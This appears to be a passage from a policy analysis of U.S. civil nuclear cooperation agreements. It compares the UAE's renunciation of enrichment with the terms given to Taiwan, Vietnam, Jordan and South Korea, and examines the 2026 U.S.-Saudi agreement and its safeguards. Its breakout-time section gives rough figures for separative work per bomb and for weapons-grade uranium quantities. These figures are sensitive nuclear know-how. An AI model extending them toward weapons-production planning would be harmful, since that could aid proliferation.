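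The term "gold standard" now has two meanings. *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (Davenport, 2026) gives the stricter one, in which a partner forgoes enrichment and reprocessing and also adopts an Additional Protocol. Menton counts two agreements out of 26 that qualify, those with the UAE and Taiwan. The looser meaning requires only the Additional Protocol. Energy Secretary Chris Wright seemed to have this one in mind in 2026 when he defended the Saudi agreement by claiming that only two U.S. partners had accepted the protocol. Menton points out that all of them have except Argentina and Brazil.

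The confusion matters a great deal in practice. Nearly every American partner meets the gold standard if it means only the protocol. If it also means renouncing enrichment, the UAE is the exception, and a government that refuses the same terms can point to two dozen others that never accepted them.

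## Taiwan, Vietnam, Jordan and South Korea: why the UAE terms did not become the rule

In September 2026 the United States had 26 agreements for civil nuclear cooperation in force. By Menton's count, only the UAE and Taiwan had promised in theirs to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* gives the same total for December 2024. Those agreements cover 50 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA, because one agreement with Euratom covers the whole European Union. Thailand signed a new agreement in January 2025, so the current total may be 27.

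The count exaggerates how rare the UAE's terms are, because many of the 26 agreements are older than the UAE's. Several partners, such as Japan, Brazil and some Euratom members, also already had enrichment plants that they would not have closed for American trade. A fairer test covers only the states without nuclear weapons that signed new or renewed agreements after the UAE did. Of these, only Taiwan accepted a binding ban. The others include Australia, Vietnam, South Korea, Norway, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

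### Taiwan: an old ban in a new text

The United States had policed Taiwan's nuclear work since the 1970s. Taiwan had a secret weapons programme, and in 1976, under American pressure, it promised not to reprocess spent fuel, but some of the work continued. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the CIA left for the United States, and American officials then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for the programme.

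Taiwan also depended on the United States more than any other partner did. American companies had designed all its power reactors, which produced about a fifth of its electricity. Taiwan also relied on American support against China. Few governments recognise Taiwan, so it could hardly have found another supplier willing to sign a full nuclear agreement.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Negotiating Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2012), the United States and Taiwan understood from the start that their new agreement would formalize a policy Washington had enforced for four decades. Carnegie expected the agreement to set no precedent, because Washington had far less leverage over the other governments it was negotiating with and might have more important aims in dealing with them. The two sides signed the agreement in December 2013, and it took effect in June 2014. It has no end date,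 but either side may end it with a year's notice.

Taiwan's signature is therefore weak evidence that the UAE's terms could spread. The UAE had offered to give up enrichment before anyone asked, and Taiwan was already subject to the ban. Taiwan closed its last power reactor in May 2025, which left the UAE as the only partner running power reactors under a binding renunciation.

### Vietnam: a statement of intent

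Vietnam wanted an American agreement but was far less dependent on one. In 2010 it had chosen Russia to build its first nuclear power station and Japan to build the second, so it did not urgently need what Washington was withholding. By 2012 Vietnamese officials had told their American counterparts that they did not want to negotiate on terms that required Vietnam to give up its fuel-cycle rights, although they had no plans for an enrichment plant.

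The two governments settled on a sentence in the preamble of the agreement they signed in May 2014. It records Vietnam's intention to buy fuel services on the international market instead of acquiring sensitive nuclear technology. A preamble creates no duty by itself. If Vietnam later built a centrifuge plant with its own uranium and technology from elsewhere, it would be going back on a stated intention, but the United States would have no right under the agreement to stop cooperating or take back its goods on that ground, as it would under Article 7 of the UAE agreement.

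The sentence still has some value. Building an enrichment plant would embarrass a government that had declared it did not need one, and critics inside and outside the country could cite the declaration. But Vietnam gave up almost nothing, which is probably why it agreed.

### Jordan: no agreement at all

Jordan had more reason than Vietnam to keep the option of making its own fuel. It imports nearly all its energy and has uranium deposits that it hoped to mine and perhaps turn into fuel. It accepted an Additional Protocol in 1998, years before most of its neighbours. Its officials objected to conditions that went beyond the NPT and applied only to a single region or country.

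Washington had less room to compromise with Jordan than with Vietnam. Because the UAE's agreement contained an equal-terms clause, giving Jordan a preamble like Vietnam's would have given the UAE grounds to ask for the same, and could have undone the only renunciation that American negotiators had obtained in the Middle East. The clause was meant to protect the UAE from unfair treatment, but it made the next agreement harder to reach because it also set the terms for the UAE's neighbours, and Jordan would not accept them.

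In October 2013 Jordan chose a Russian company to build two 1,000-megawatt reactors, but it dropped the project in 2018 because of the cost. Today it has no power reactor and no 123 agreement. Jordan kept its freedom to enrich uranium but has never used it, so both it and the United States could claim that events had proved them right.

### The argument in Washington

American officials disagreed about whether to ask every partner for the UAE's terms. Daniel Poneman, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, was the best-known advocate of deciding case by case, and the nuclear industry supported him. Some non-proliferation officials wanted to keep to the UAE model. In January 2012 the State and Energy Departments told Congress that they would decide country by country, which angered members of both parties, and the administration resumed its review. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the debate was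 holding up negotiations with Jordan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Vietnam that August.

The review ended shortly before a Senate hearing in January 2014. By then, Taiwan's agreement was before Congress and negotiators had initialled Vietnam's. At the hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-579*, the chair asked whether the United States should require its partners to forgo enrichment and reprocessing completely. The administration still said no. Its negotiators would try to limit the spread of both technologies in every agreement, but would choose the means to suit the partner. Senator Bob Corker, the committee's senior Republican, complained that the lack of a consistent policy sent other countries a mixed message.

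Members of Congress tried to impose consistency by law. A bill that Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen introduced in 2011 would have required both chambers to approve any agreement with a partner that refused to forgo enrichment and reprocessing or to accept an Additional Protocol, rather than letting the agreement take effect by default. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, but it never became law. Senators Marco Rubio and Edward Markey later wrote a bill that applied the same two conditions to Saudi Arabia alone, which also did not pass, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2026 Rubio, by then Secretary of State, co-signed the memorandum recommending a Saudi agreement that contains neither condition.

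Congress has written only the inspection part of the UAE's terms into law. A 2019 provision requires the President to report to Congress before going ahead with an agreement with a country that has no Additional Protocol. This part was easier to enact because nearly every partner already had a protocol, and the President could still make exceptions by reporting them. There was no comparable consensus on enrichment.

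### What the newest partners signed

The agreements of the past three years show the terms American negotiators now treat as normal. The Philippines signed in November 2023, Singapore in July 2024 and Thailand in January 2025. Thailand's agreement runs until 2065, according to the encyclopedia entry *Section 123 Agreement*. All three countries already had Additional Protocols in force when they signed, and they accepted the consent rights that Section 123 requires, but Menton's count implies that none of them made a binding promise to forgo enrichment.

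None of the three is likely to enrich uranium. The only power reactor in the Philippines, which an American company built at Bataan in the 1980s, never produced electricity, and Singapore has not decided whether to build one. A renunciation would have been a small sacrifice for them, but it would also have achieved little, and Washington was trying to draw Southeast Asian governments closer while China and Russia courted them as customers.

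Since then, the pressure has been for more agreements. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the State Department to pursue at least 20 new ones before the 120th Congress ends in January 2029. The United States and Armenia announced in February 2026 that they had finished negotiating one. The 20-agreement target makes it harder for negotiators to spend years on a clause that most partners will resist.

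### South Korea, from veto to promised path

South Korea is a harder case than any of these because it has a large nuclear industry and wants to enrich uranium. The agreement that governed its nuclear trade with the United States for four decades took its final form in 1974 and required American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel. That control soon mattered to Washington, because President Park Chung-hee had started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor and warned of damage to the alliance, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

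In 1992 the two Koreas promised each other that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the promise, and in November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges. South Korea has built no such plant, although its scientists did the small experiments it disclosed in 2004.

Talks on a successor to the 1974 agreement had begun a month before the North's centrifuges came to light. Seoul wanted the kind of long-term advance consent that Japan had had since 1988, partly because storage pools at its power stations were filling with spent fuel and it bought all its enriched uranium abroad. More recently, about a third of that uranium came from Russia. South Korean scientists were also developing pyroprocessing, which treats spent fuel with electric current in molten salt and leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. They argued that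 this mixture was much less useful for weapons than pure plutonium. American officials regarded the method as reprocessing, since a state with the mixture could separate the plutonium with further work. In 2011 the two governments began a ten-year joint study.

They could not agree before the old agreement was due to expire in March 2014, so they extended it by two years and signed a new one in June 2015. Its terms fall between those of the UAE and those of Japan:

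- South Korea does not renounce enrichment or reprocessing.
- It may enrich uranium covered by the agreement to below 20% if the two governments agree after consulting in a joint high-level commission.
- It received advance consent for the early steps of pyroprocessing in existing laboratories, but not for the step that recovers plutonium.
- It may send spent fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing.

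The commission let both governments claim success. Korean ministers could tell voters that enrichment was now possible, and American officials could tell Congress that it still needed U.S. consent. Washington did not give that consent for ten years.

That changed in November 2025, when the two governments issued a joint fact sheet after a summit between President Lee Jae Myung and Trump. In it, the United States backed a path to Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civil purposes and approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in return and received tariff concessions. The Arms Control Association describes the American support for enrichment and reprocessing as a reversal of long-standing opposition, and adds that the United States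 will not supply the enrichment technology.

South Korea would therefore have to develop its own centrifuges or buy them from a foreign supplier. It belongs to the NPT and has an Additional Protocol, so it could probably qualify under the NSG's 2011 criteria, and its 1992 promise would not disqualify it. South Korea has some 26,000 megawatts of reactors. If Holdren's figures for one large reactor hold for all of them, fuelling the fleet takes about 3.8 million separative work units a year, or some 75,000 modern centrifuges. The same capacity could produce enough enriched uranium for nearly 400 bombs of the simplest design each year. A plant of that size could make commercial sense, unlike one for a country with two reactors, but it would also give South Korea a very large latent weapons capability, and even a plant a twentieth as large would be significant.

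### Talks without a second round

Formal negotiations opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026. The next round was due in July, but the governments had not set a date by 1 October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* quoted an American official in Seoul, who said on 29 October that he saw opportunities to work together on enrichment and reprocessing but that "there are a lot of issues". The two foreign ministers met in Paris on 10 November, but The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US top diplomats discuss N. Korea, bilateral issues in Paris* (2026) still reported no substantial progress.

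The delay has little to do with safeguards. South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that slow progress on the investment projects has held up the security talks. The commitments are not legally conditional on one another, but Ji finds that they are linked in practice. Washington has in effect made a non-proliferation restriction part of a trade bargain, and lifting it now depends on progress on power stations and gas projects in the United States.

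In 1976 the United States could threaten to withhold a reactor from South Korea. Seoul now has leverage of its own, because the United States needs South Korean companies to help build American reactors. The US Department of Commerce has outlined a $120 billion plan for eight reactors in the United States, and World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reports that two of them would be of Korean design. Park's *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (2026) reports that a US official described Korean companies as "almost mandatory" partners in the expansion.

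The law would probably also let the administration give its consent through the 2015 commission, without a vote or a 90-day review in Congress. Seoul wants to revise the agreement itself. That would give it firmer rights, but the revised text would go before Congress, where Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. Lee has asked his government to build support in both parties.

The submarines would need a separate fuel arrangement, because material supplied under a 123 agreement may not serve any military purpose. In September 2026 South Korea notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). Article 14 allows a state to take nuclear material out of normal safeguards while using it for a non-explosive military purpose, such as fueling a submarine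 reactor. Inspectors would have a harder job in a country that both enriched uranium and could lawfully move some of it beyond their routine checks.

### Would a uniform rule have been better?

Supporters of a single rule argue that it treats partners equally. If every new partner has to give up enrichment, no government has to explain at home why Washington trusts it less than its neighbour. Each exception also makes the next request harder to refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks which country will want an exception next, starting with the Emiratis. There is some evidence for this worry. In November 2025 the United States opened a path to enrichment for South Korea and announced a framework with Saudi Arabia that led to a path for the Saudis too.

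A binding renunciation also covers a danger that inspections do not. McGoldrick notes that a state could lawfully acquire enrichment and reprocessing plants under safeguards, make weapons-usable material, and leave the NPT on three months' notice without, strictly speaking, violating it. An Additional Protocol helps inspectors find secret plants but provides no grounds for objecting to declared ones. McGoldrick also finds little evidence that a power reactor programme by itself makes a government more likely to seek weapons, so it would make sense for a rule to allow reactors and exclude enrichment and reprocessing plants.

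Opponents reply that most buyers do not want to enrich. In 2011, McGoldrick found that very few states without the technology showed real interest in acquiring it soon. Two 1,000-megawatt reactors need fewer than 300,000 separative work units a year, while the plants that dominate the market produce several million, so a small national plant would make expensive fuel. On this view, the United States would use its influence to obtain a promise not to do something that is already uneconomic, and would offend governments that regard the promise as a loss of rights.

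In these cases, the commercial argument looks weaker than its advocates suggest. Vietnam got an agreement on easy terms but has not bought an American reactor. Jordan got no agreement, and the Russian company it chose never built a reactor there. South Korea better illustrates the harm a strict rule could have done. Had its agreement lapsed, American companies could no longer have exported reactor parts and fuel to it. That could have disrupted Korean work on the UAE's reactors at Barakah, which the strictest American agreement had made possible.

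Some analysts would focus on inspection instead. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe proposals to rely more on inspectors' access and better monitoring, and to favour black-box supply, especially for new types of reactor. They also noted that more than sixty countries had yet to ratify an Additional Protocol, so this approach would also require persuading countries to accept it.

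South Korea's history suggests that a promise to give up a technology is worth something even when the government making it does not currently want that technology. Seoul promised in 1992 to do without enrichment, later wanted it, and still has no enrichment plant. The American veto and the alliance probably did more to restrain it than the 1992 declaration, which the North had already broken. But interests change, and it is much easier to get a promise from a country before it has an industry that would benefit from breaking it.

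Fully equal treatment was never possible, however. South Korea compared itself with Japan, and a rule for new partners would not have resolved that grievance. The 2011 bill came closest to solving this problem. It would have let a President make exceptions for a partner like South Korea, but only if both chambers voted to approve them. Under the present rules, opponents of softer terms have to find the votes to block them.

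## Saudi Arabia, 2026: cooperation without the Additional Protocol

In 2008 Saudi Arabia and the UAE each signed a non-binding memorandum with the United States, declaring that they would buy nuclear fuel abroad rather than enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. By the end of 2009 the UAE had turned its declaration into a treaty obligation. But the 123 agreement that Saudi Arabia signed on 22 July 2026 sets out a possible route to enrichment on Saudi soil, and Saudi Arabia did not have to accept an Additional Protocol in return.

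### Why the earlier talks failed

Saudi Arabia approved a national atomic energy project in July 2017, with plans for large and small reactors to generate electricity and desalinate water. According to the Congressional Research Service, oil and gas produced about 99% of the country's electricity in 2023. In 2022 Saudi Arabia invited technical bids for two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each at Khor Duweihin, on the coast between Qatar and the UAE. By July 2024 it had reportedly approved bidders from China, France, South Korea and Russia. The US Energy Department had let American companies market their designs there since 2017, but those companies could not export a reactor without a 123 agreement.

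By then Saudi officials no longer spoke of relying on foreign fuel. In 2019 the energy minister said his country wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment, and in 2023 he said it would also export fuel. The economic case for a domestic fuel cycle is weak. Saudi uranium deposits are "severely uneconomic" to mine, according to a joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency cited by the Arms Control Association. Based on a scaling up of Holdren's figures, the two planned reactors would need about 410,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, a fraction of what the large commercial plants produce. The reactors themselves would at least free oil and gas for export.

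The Obama administration sought an agreement from 2012, and the first Trump administration tried again in 2018. Both asked for the UAE's terms, and Saudi Arabia refused. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the talks had made no significant progress because the two sides still disagreed about the Additional Protocol and limits on enrichment and reprocessing. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, Congress restricted the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, from supporting nuclear sales to Saudi Arabia until the kingdom accepted those conditions.

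The Biden administration made nuclear cooperation part of a larger deal in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel. In September 2023, Washington was considering an American-run enrichment operation in the kingdom, according to a press report citing unnamed American and Israeli officials. Hamas attacked Israel weeks later. The talks resumed but failed. JINSA, a Washington institute that works on American and Israeli security, says in *With the Saudi Deal, Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms* that the Saudis were reluctant to accept the protocol or limits on enrichment, and would not recognise Israel while it occupied Gaza.

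The Saudi objection was partly about equal treatment. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute, Riyadh regards the UAE's renunciation of enrichment as a voluntary exception that must not become the regional rule. Saudi and Egyptian officials have complained that non-proliferation advocates tolerated a nuclear-armed Israel and, under the 2015 deal, an Iranian enrichment programme, while expecting Arab states to forgo both. The UAE's ambassador reportedly had a similar grievance in 2015, though the UAE had already signed its agreement.

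### What Saudi leaders have said about the bomb

These talks were harder than those with Jordan or Vietnam because Saudi leaders have said publicly that they would want a nuclear weapon if Iran got one. In March 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that his country did not want a bomb, but that if Iran developed one "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Adel al-Jubeir, then foreign minister, repeated the point that June. Foreign minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan said in 2022 that if Iran got an operational weapon, "all bets are off".

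The position is older than the crown prince's rule. In a piece for JINSA, a former US official recalls hearing King Abdullah state it explicitly on a visit in 2006. The former official also points to the recent mutual defence agreement between Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, the home of the Khan network.

There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations, and it has no plant that can make weapons material. Its leaders may have threatened to match an Iranian bomb mainly to push Washington to restrain Iran. But if they carried out the threat, they would do so openly and quickly after an Iranian test. Inspections give little protection against a government that runs a declared plant lawfully and then leaves the NPT. The threat is therefore a reason to keep such plants out of Saudi Arabia as well as to improve inspections, and the 2026 agreement is weaker than the UAE's on both.

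### From declaration to signature

During the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, the two governments signed a joint declaration that negotiations were complete. Saudi Gazette (2025) described the declaration as the 123 agreement, but neither side had signed the agreement itself. The White House said that American companies would be the kingdom's "partners of choice" and that cooperation would meet strong non-proliferation standards.

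That month the administration also sent Congress the report that the 2019 law requires when a partner has no Additional Protocol. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration promised in published excerpts a bilateral safeguards agreement with "additional safeguards and verification measures" for the most sensitive areas of cooperation. PBS reports that these areas included enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing, but administration officials said the safeguards arrangement was "not about enrichment". That was hard to believe, since there would be no need to negotiate inspections for an enrichment plant if nobody expected one to be built. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) drew the same inference in July, before the text was public.

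Trump approved the agreement on 16 July 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed on 22 July, the day the two governments announced it. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), presented the 123 agreement and the bilateral safeguards agreement together. The administration sent both to Congress on 24 August.

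### Enrichment after a joint study

The agreement lasts 30 years and allows exports of reactors, equipment, low-enriched fuel and some fuel-cycle information. Saudi Arabia needs American consent to reprocess spent fuel or to pass supplied goods to anyone else. These terms are ordinary, but the agreement also includes an unusual Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study, which would begin as soon as the agreement is in force and last two years.

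According to text quoted by the Arms Control Association, uranium supplied under the agreement, or produced with supplied equipment, "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" once the study is complete. The two governments would use the study to choose suitable technology, including technology that still needs development in the United States. The study would also consider proliferation risks and how well the IAEA could inspect a plant. The governments would then consult on transferring "sensitive nuclear facilities or sensitive nuclear technologies". The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

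Any plant that used American technology could enrich uranium only to 5%. It could go up to 20% only if the two governments completed a further study on high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel for some small and advanced reactors.

The opening therefore depends on American consent, as South Korea's did under its 2015 agreement. South Korea waited ten years for that consent, which did not come with American technology. The Saudi study has a two-year timetable, and its stated subjects include the long-term commercial feasibility of enrichment capacity in both countries. Planning such a study would be odd if Washington expected to refuse. Congress would probably not need to vote on a written consent after the study, so the current review is members' main chance to influence the decision.

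Richard Nephew, a former US official who worked on the Iran negotiations, changed his mind about these clauses. In *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (29 July 2026), before the text was public, he criticised both the route to enrichment and the weaker inspections. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), he judged that the text handles enrichment "reasonably well". He was reassured that the study must weigh proliferation risk and American interests as well as economics, and he welcomed its coverage of conversion, the step that turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need. Without a conversion plant, Saudi Arabia could not make large amounts of feed for a hidden enrichment plant.

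His point about conversion is good, but the clause the Arms Control Association quotes applies to uranium connected with the agreement. Unless a side letter extends it, the clause would not cover a conversion plant that another country supplied and that ran on Saudi ore.

Nephew also argues that the 5% cap, if inspectors can verify it, would keep Saudi Arabia a reasonable distance from weapons material. That distance depends on the size of the enrichment plant. Holdren's figures imply that a bomb of the simplest design needs about 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Enriching that much from 5% to weapons grade would take about 2,800 separative work units (SWU).

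| Plant | Capacity per year | Work time for one bomb from a 5% stock | From a 20% stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot plant | 10,000 SWU | about 100 days | about 35 days |
| Plant able to fuel the two planned reactors | 410,000 SWU | about 2.5 days | less than 1 day |

These are minimum times. Operators would need about 950 kg of 5% uranium to start, and extra days or weeks to rearrange the centrifuges or run the uranium through them repeatedly. But a plant that supplied the Saudi reactors would produce many times that amount of uranium each year, so the 5% cap gives very little warning time at a commercial plant, though it gives useful warning at a pilot plant. The study could recommend a limit on the plant's capacity and stockpile, which would add more warning time than the cap.

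### The black box and the ten-year wait

Press reports described an arrangement, not included in the published agreement, in which the United States would build a "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia and keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuge technology. According to the Wall Street Journal, if the study did not support such a plant, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to develop enrichment on its own or with another supplier.

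*Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that the 123 agreement contains no black-box terms. The agreement does bar the transfer of "restricted data", the U.S. legal category for classified information on nuclear weapons and on producing the material for them. That should keep classified centrifuge designs from reaching Saudi Arabia, but it does not settle who would run or guard the plant.

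David Albright, the arms control expert who had warned in 2008 about smuggling through Dubai, commented on the deal before its text was public. In a post that JINSA quotes, he asked whether it was a new way to stop proliferation or "a proliferation-prone mistake". His answer depended on who controlled the plant, which he thought should be run by American staff with American security clearances. That is stricter than the usual black box, where the buyer operates the plant and only the design is secret.

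Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, had considered the same idea in 2024 for Brookings, a Washington research institute, and advised against it for the time being. He thought only Americans could be allowed to operate such a plant, inspections would have to go beyond the Additional Protocol, and Washington might need troops nearby to deter the Saudi government from seizing it. He also mentioned speculation about a remote shutdown mechanism. The Arms Control Association adds that knowledge could leak through the joint study, the Saudi regulator's questions about the plant, or the information Saudi Arabia must declare to the IAEA.

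War makes physical security even harder. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers who attributed more than 1,200 missile and rocket attacks on Saudi energy and government sites between February and May 2026 to Iran and groups it backs.

Einhorn also proposed that Saudi Arabia forgo all enrichment, alone or with any partner, for perhaps ten years, but under his plan Washington and Riyadh would then decide together whether to extend the moratorium. In the reported version, Saudi Arabia could start enriching by itself after ten years without Washington's agreement.

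### Chosen suppliers and two secret letters

The ten-year clause, if it exists, is probably in one of two confidential side letters that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Wright mentioned in their memorandum to the President. Congress has the letters but the public does not, and FDD reports from a congressional source that they remain classified. Their contents affect any judgement of the deal. Nephew found the official text better than the deal described in the press, partly because it lacked the moratorium and its exit. If the exit is in a side letter, the press reports were right about it.

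The second letter reportedly deals with American suppliers. In the published text, Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "Qualified Suppliers" for its reactors, its fuel and every other part of the fuel cycle. These include companies that hold or have applied for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence, and those with funding or authorisation from the Energy Department. Any other company can qualify if both governments accept it in writing, so a foreign builder could be included.

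The clause offers less commercial benefit than it seems to. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* describes the deal as calling for AP1000 reactors from Westinghouse, an American manufacturer owned by two Canadian companies. The Arms Control Association says that nothing in the deal guarantees a sale and that its effect on the four existing bidders is unclear. It also notes that the Bush administration made similar promises about India. A Saudi enrichment and fuel industry would also take away the long fuel contracts that make reactor sales profitable. The Russian company Rosatom includes such contracts in its bids for this reason.

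The clause may matter more for non-proliferation. If Saudi Arabia must use suppliers that Washington accepts for the whole fuel cycle, it could not buy centrifuges from China without breaking the agreement. While it lasts, the ban on other sources would then partly serve the same purpose as Article 7 in the UAE, though it would not stop Saudi engineers from building their own centrifuges. Its strength depends on the exclusivity terms in the second letter.

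### Two inspection regimes compared

Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 2009, though some accounts, including one from the Arms Control Association, date it to 2024. In 2024, the kingdom gave up its small quantities protocol, which the IAEA had repeatedly asked it to do while an Argentine company built a research reactor in the country. The reactor is complete but has no fuel yet.

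The new bilateral safeguards agreement would add to the 2009 agreement. The IAEA would carry it out, and the IAEA Board must approve it before any cooperative nuclear work begins. Several provisions are modeled closely on the Additional Protocol and differ mainly in where they apply.

| Subject | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | The whole country | "Covered sites", where US-Saudi cooperation takes place |
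| Buildings declared | Every building on each nuclear site | Each building where cooperative work takes place |
| Fuel-cycle research | Government-linked work anywhere, even without nuclear material | Work at covered sites |
| Manufacture of nuclear equipment | 15 listed kinds, anywhere | Work connected with the cooperation agreement |
| Trade | Exports of listed equipment, and imports on request | Imports from the United States and exports of covered material |
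| Mining and milling | Location, capacity and yearly output | Apparently nothing, if Saudi Arabia works alone |
| Plans | Ten years ahead | Ten years ahead |
| First declaration | Within 180 days, then yearly updates | The same |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on site | The same, at covered sites |
| Environmental samples | At places the IAEA names | At covered sites |
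| Undeclared places | Access to resolve a question | No right of access; the governments consult the IAEA |

The terms are strong at the covered sites. Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the agreement must take place on a covered site, so the terms would apply to any American-supplied enrichment plant. Inspectors could enter to verify Saudi declarations as well as to resolve a question, which is slightly broader than the grounds the protocol gives for entering workshops. Some opponents have complained that the deal lacks snap inspections, but it does allow them at these sites.

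Everywhere else, inspectors would have only what the 2009 agreement gives them. A country with its own unreported ore could use it to supply a secret plant. Inspectors also might not learn about mining and milling that Saudi Arabia did before the agreement, so they might not know how much uranium concentrate it holds.

The last row of the table matters most. If a visit to a covered site does not settle a question, the United States and Saudi Arabia must "immediately consult" with the IAEA on how to resolve it, but Saudi Arabia does not promise to open another building. For undeclared places, the IAEA would have to fall back on the special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993.

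Reports about two sites have already raised this kind of question. In 2020 the Saudi government denied press reports that it had built a uranium ore mill with Chinese help. The State Department's proliferation assessment repeats that denial and notes that the Saudis declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could ask to take samples at both sites on a day's notice, but the bilateral agreement allows only a request for consultations unless the sites become part of the American programme.

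The State Department's assessment fits this reading. It presents the bilateral agreement as "added confidence" against the diversion of nuclear material, a danger at declared plants, and not as a way to find hidden plants. Without an Additional Protocol in force, Saudi Arabia also could not receive the IAEA's broader conclusion.

### Whether the NSG's 2011 wording leaves room

Selling American reactors and fuel to Saudi Arabia is compatible with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which require only a comprehensive safeguards agreement for these exports. Compliance would be harder if Washington authorised an enrichment plant, because the group's 2011 criteria would then call for an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", "appropriate safeguards agreements" in cooperation with the IAEA.

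American lawyers could make a respectable argument that the bilateral agreement qualifies. The IAEA would carry it out and the Board would have to approve it, as the clause seems to require. The clause says that appropriate agreements *include* regional arrangements, so other kinds may count. Negotiators wrote the alternative for Brazil and Argentina, which also give inspectors no access to undeclared places and have worse terms for short-notice visits than Saudi Arabia.

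The first objection is that "pending" implies Saudi Arabia will sign the protocol, but it has refused for more than a decade and nothing in the published terms commits it to sign later. It also has neither the existing enrichment technology nor the long record of joint inspections with a neighbour that made the exception acceptable to Jonas and colleagues.

Besides the protocol, the 2011 text calls for buyers to follow the group's guidelines and have effective export controls. The State Department acknowledges in its assessment that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations", though new laws could fix this during the two-year study. Suppliers must also consider "any relevant factors". A public threat to build a bomb is surely one, but the guidelines let each government decide how much weight to give it.

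A transfer would meet the guidelines on inspections only under a loose reading, and at present it would not meet them on export controls. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's unclassified assessment does not discuss the effect of departing from the guidelines. Since they are not binding, the main harm would be to Washington's standing the next time it objects to a Russian or Chinese sale.

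### The case for the deal

The administration's public defence has been brief. When he signed, Wright promised that the agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". The Altoona Mirror (2026) reports that Rubio, who had once co-written a bill demanding the opposite terms, had already tried to head off critics. According to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, the administration also wrote in a memo that the United States does not support a Saudi weapons programme and that cooperation is limited to peaceful uses. The State Department argues the case more fully in its assessment. It acknowledges the crown prince's "concerning public statements" but cites the kingdom's repeated commitments to the NPT, and it expects the deal to draw Saudi Arabia towards American suppliers and away from Chinese and Russian ones.

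Daniel Poneman, who argued for case-by-case terms in the Obama administration, gives the strongest version of this view in *Atomic gamble*. He argues that the NPT and the 1978 American law already set a gold standard, that American terms are stricter than any competitor's, and that harsher demands would drive the Saudis to suppliers with looser ones. He recalls that in the 1970s France and West Germany offered enrichment and reprocessing to customers such as Pakistan and Brazil to win reactor sales.

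His history also supports the other side. Those offers stopped because Washington persuaded its competitors to drop them, which it could do because it was not making such offers itself. His account of the 2026 terms, written before the text was public, also overstates American control. He says any Saudi enrichment would need American consent, but the clause covers only uranium with an American connection.

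Einhorn took a middle position in 2024. He argued that insisting on the UAE's terms would mean no agreement, and that the United States would lose its view into the Saudi programme and its influence over it, which he called "a major non-proliferation loss". But he wanted Saudi Arabia to accept an Additional Protocol, renounce reprocessing, ship its spent fuel abroad and build no enrichment plant in the near term. He also proposed that Saudi Arabia invest in an enrichment company in the United States, which would give it a fuel supply and commercial experience without centrifuges at home. Of these safeguards, the 2026 agreement secures at most the delay in enrichment, and it does not include the Additional Protocol.

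Competition from China and Russia is a good argument for offering Saudi Arabia reactors, which both have bid to build, but a weak one for offering it enrichment. FDD finds no public evidence that either country has offered Saudi Arabia enrichment or conversion. Both belong to the NSG, and a supplier that sells fuel for the life of a reactor has a commercial reason to keep the buyer from making its own. The threat of competition may justify dropping the demand for a permanent renunciation, but it does not explain why the United States should offer a plant that no competitor is known to have offered.

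### The case against

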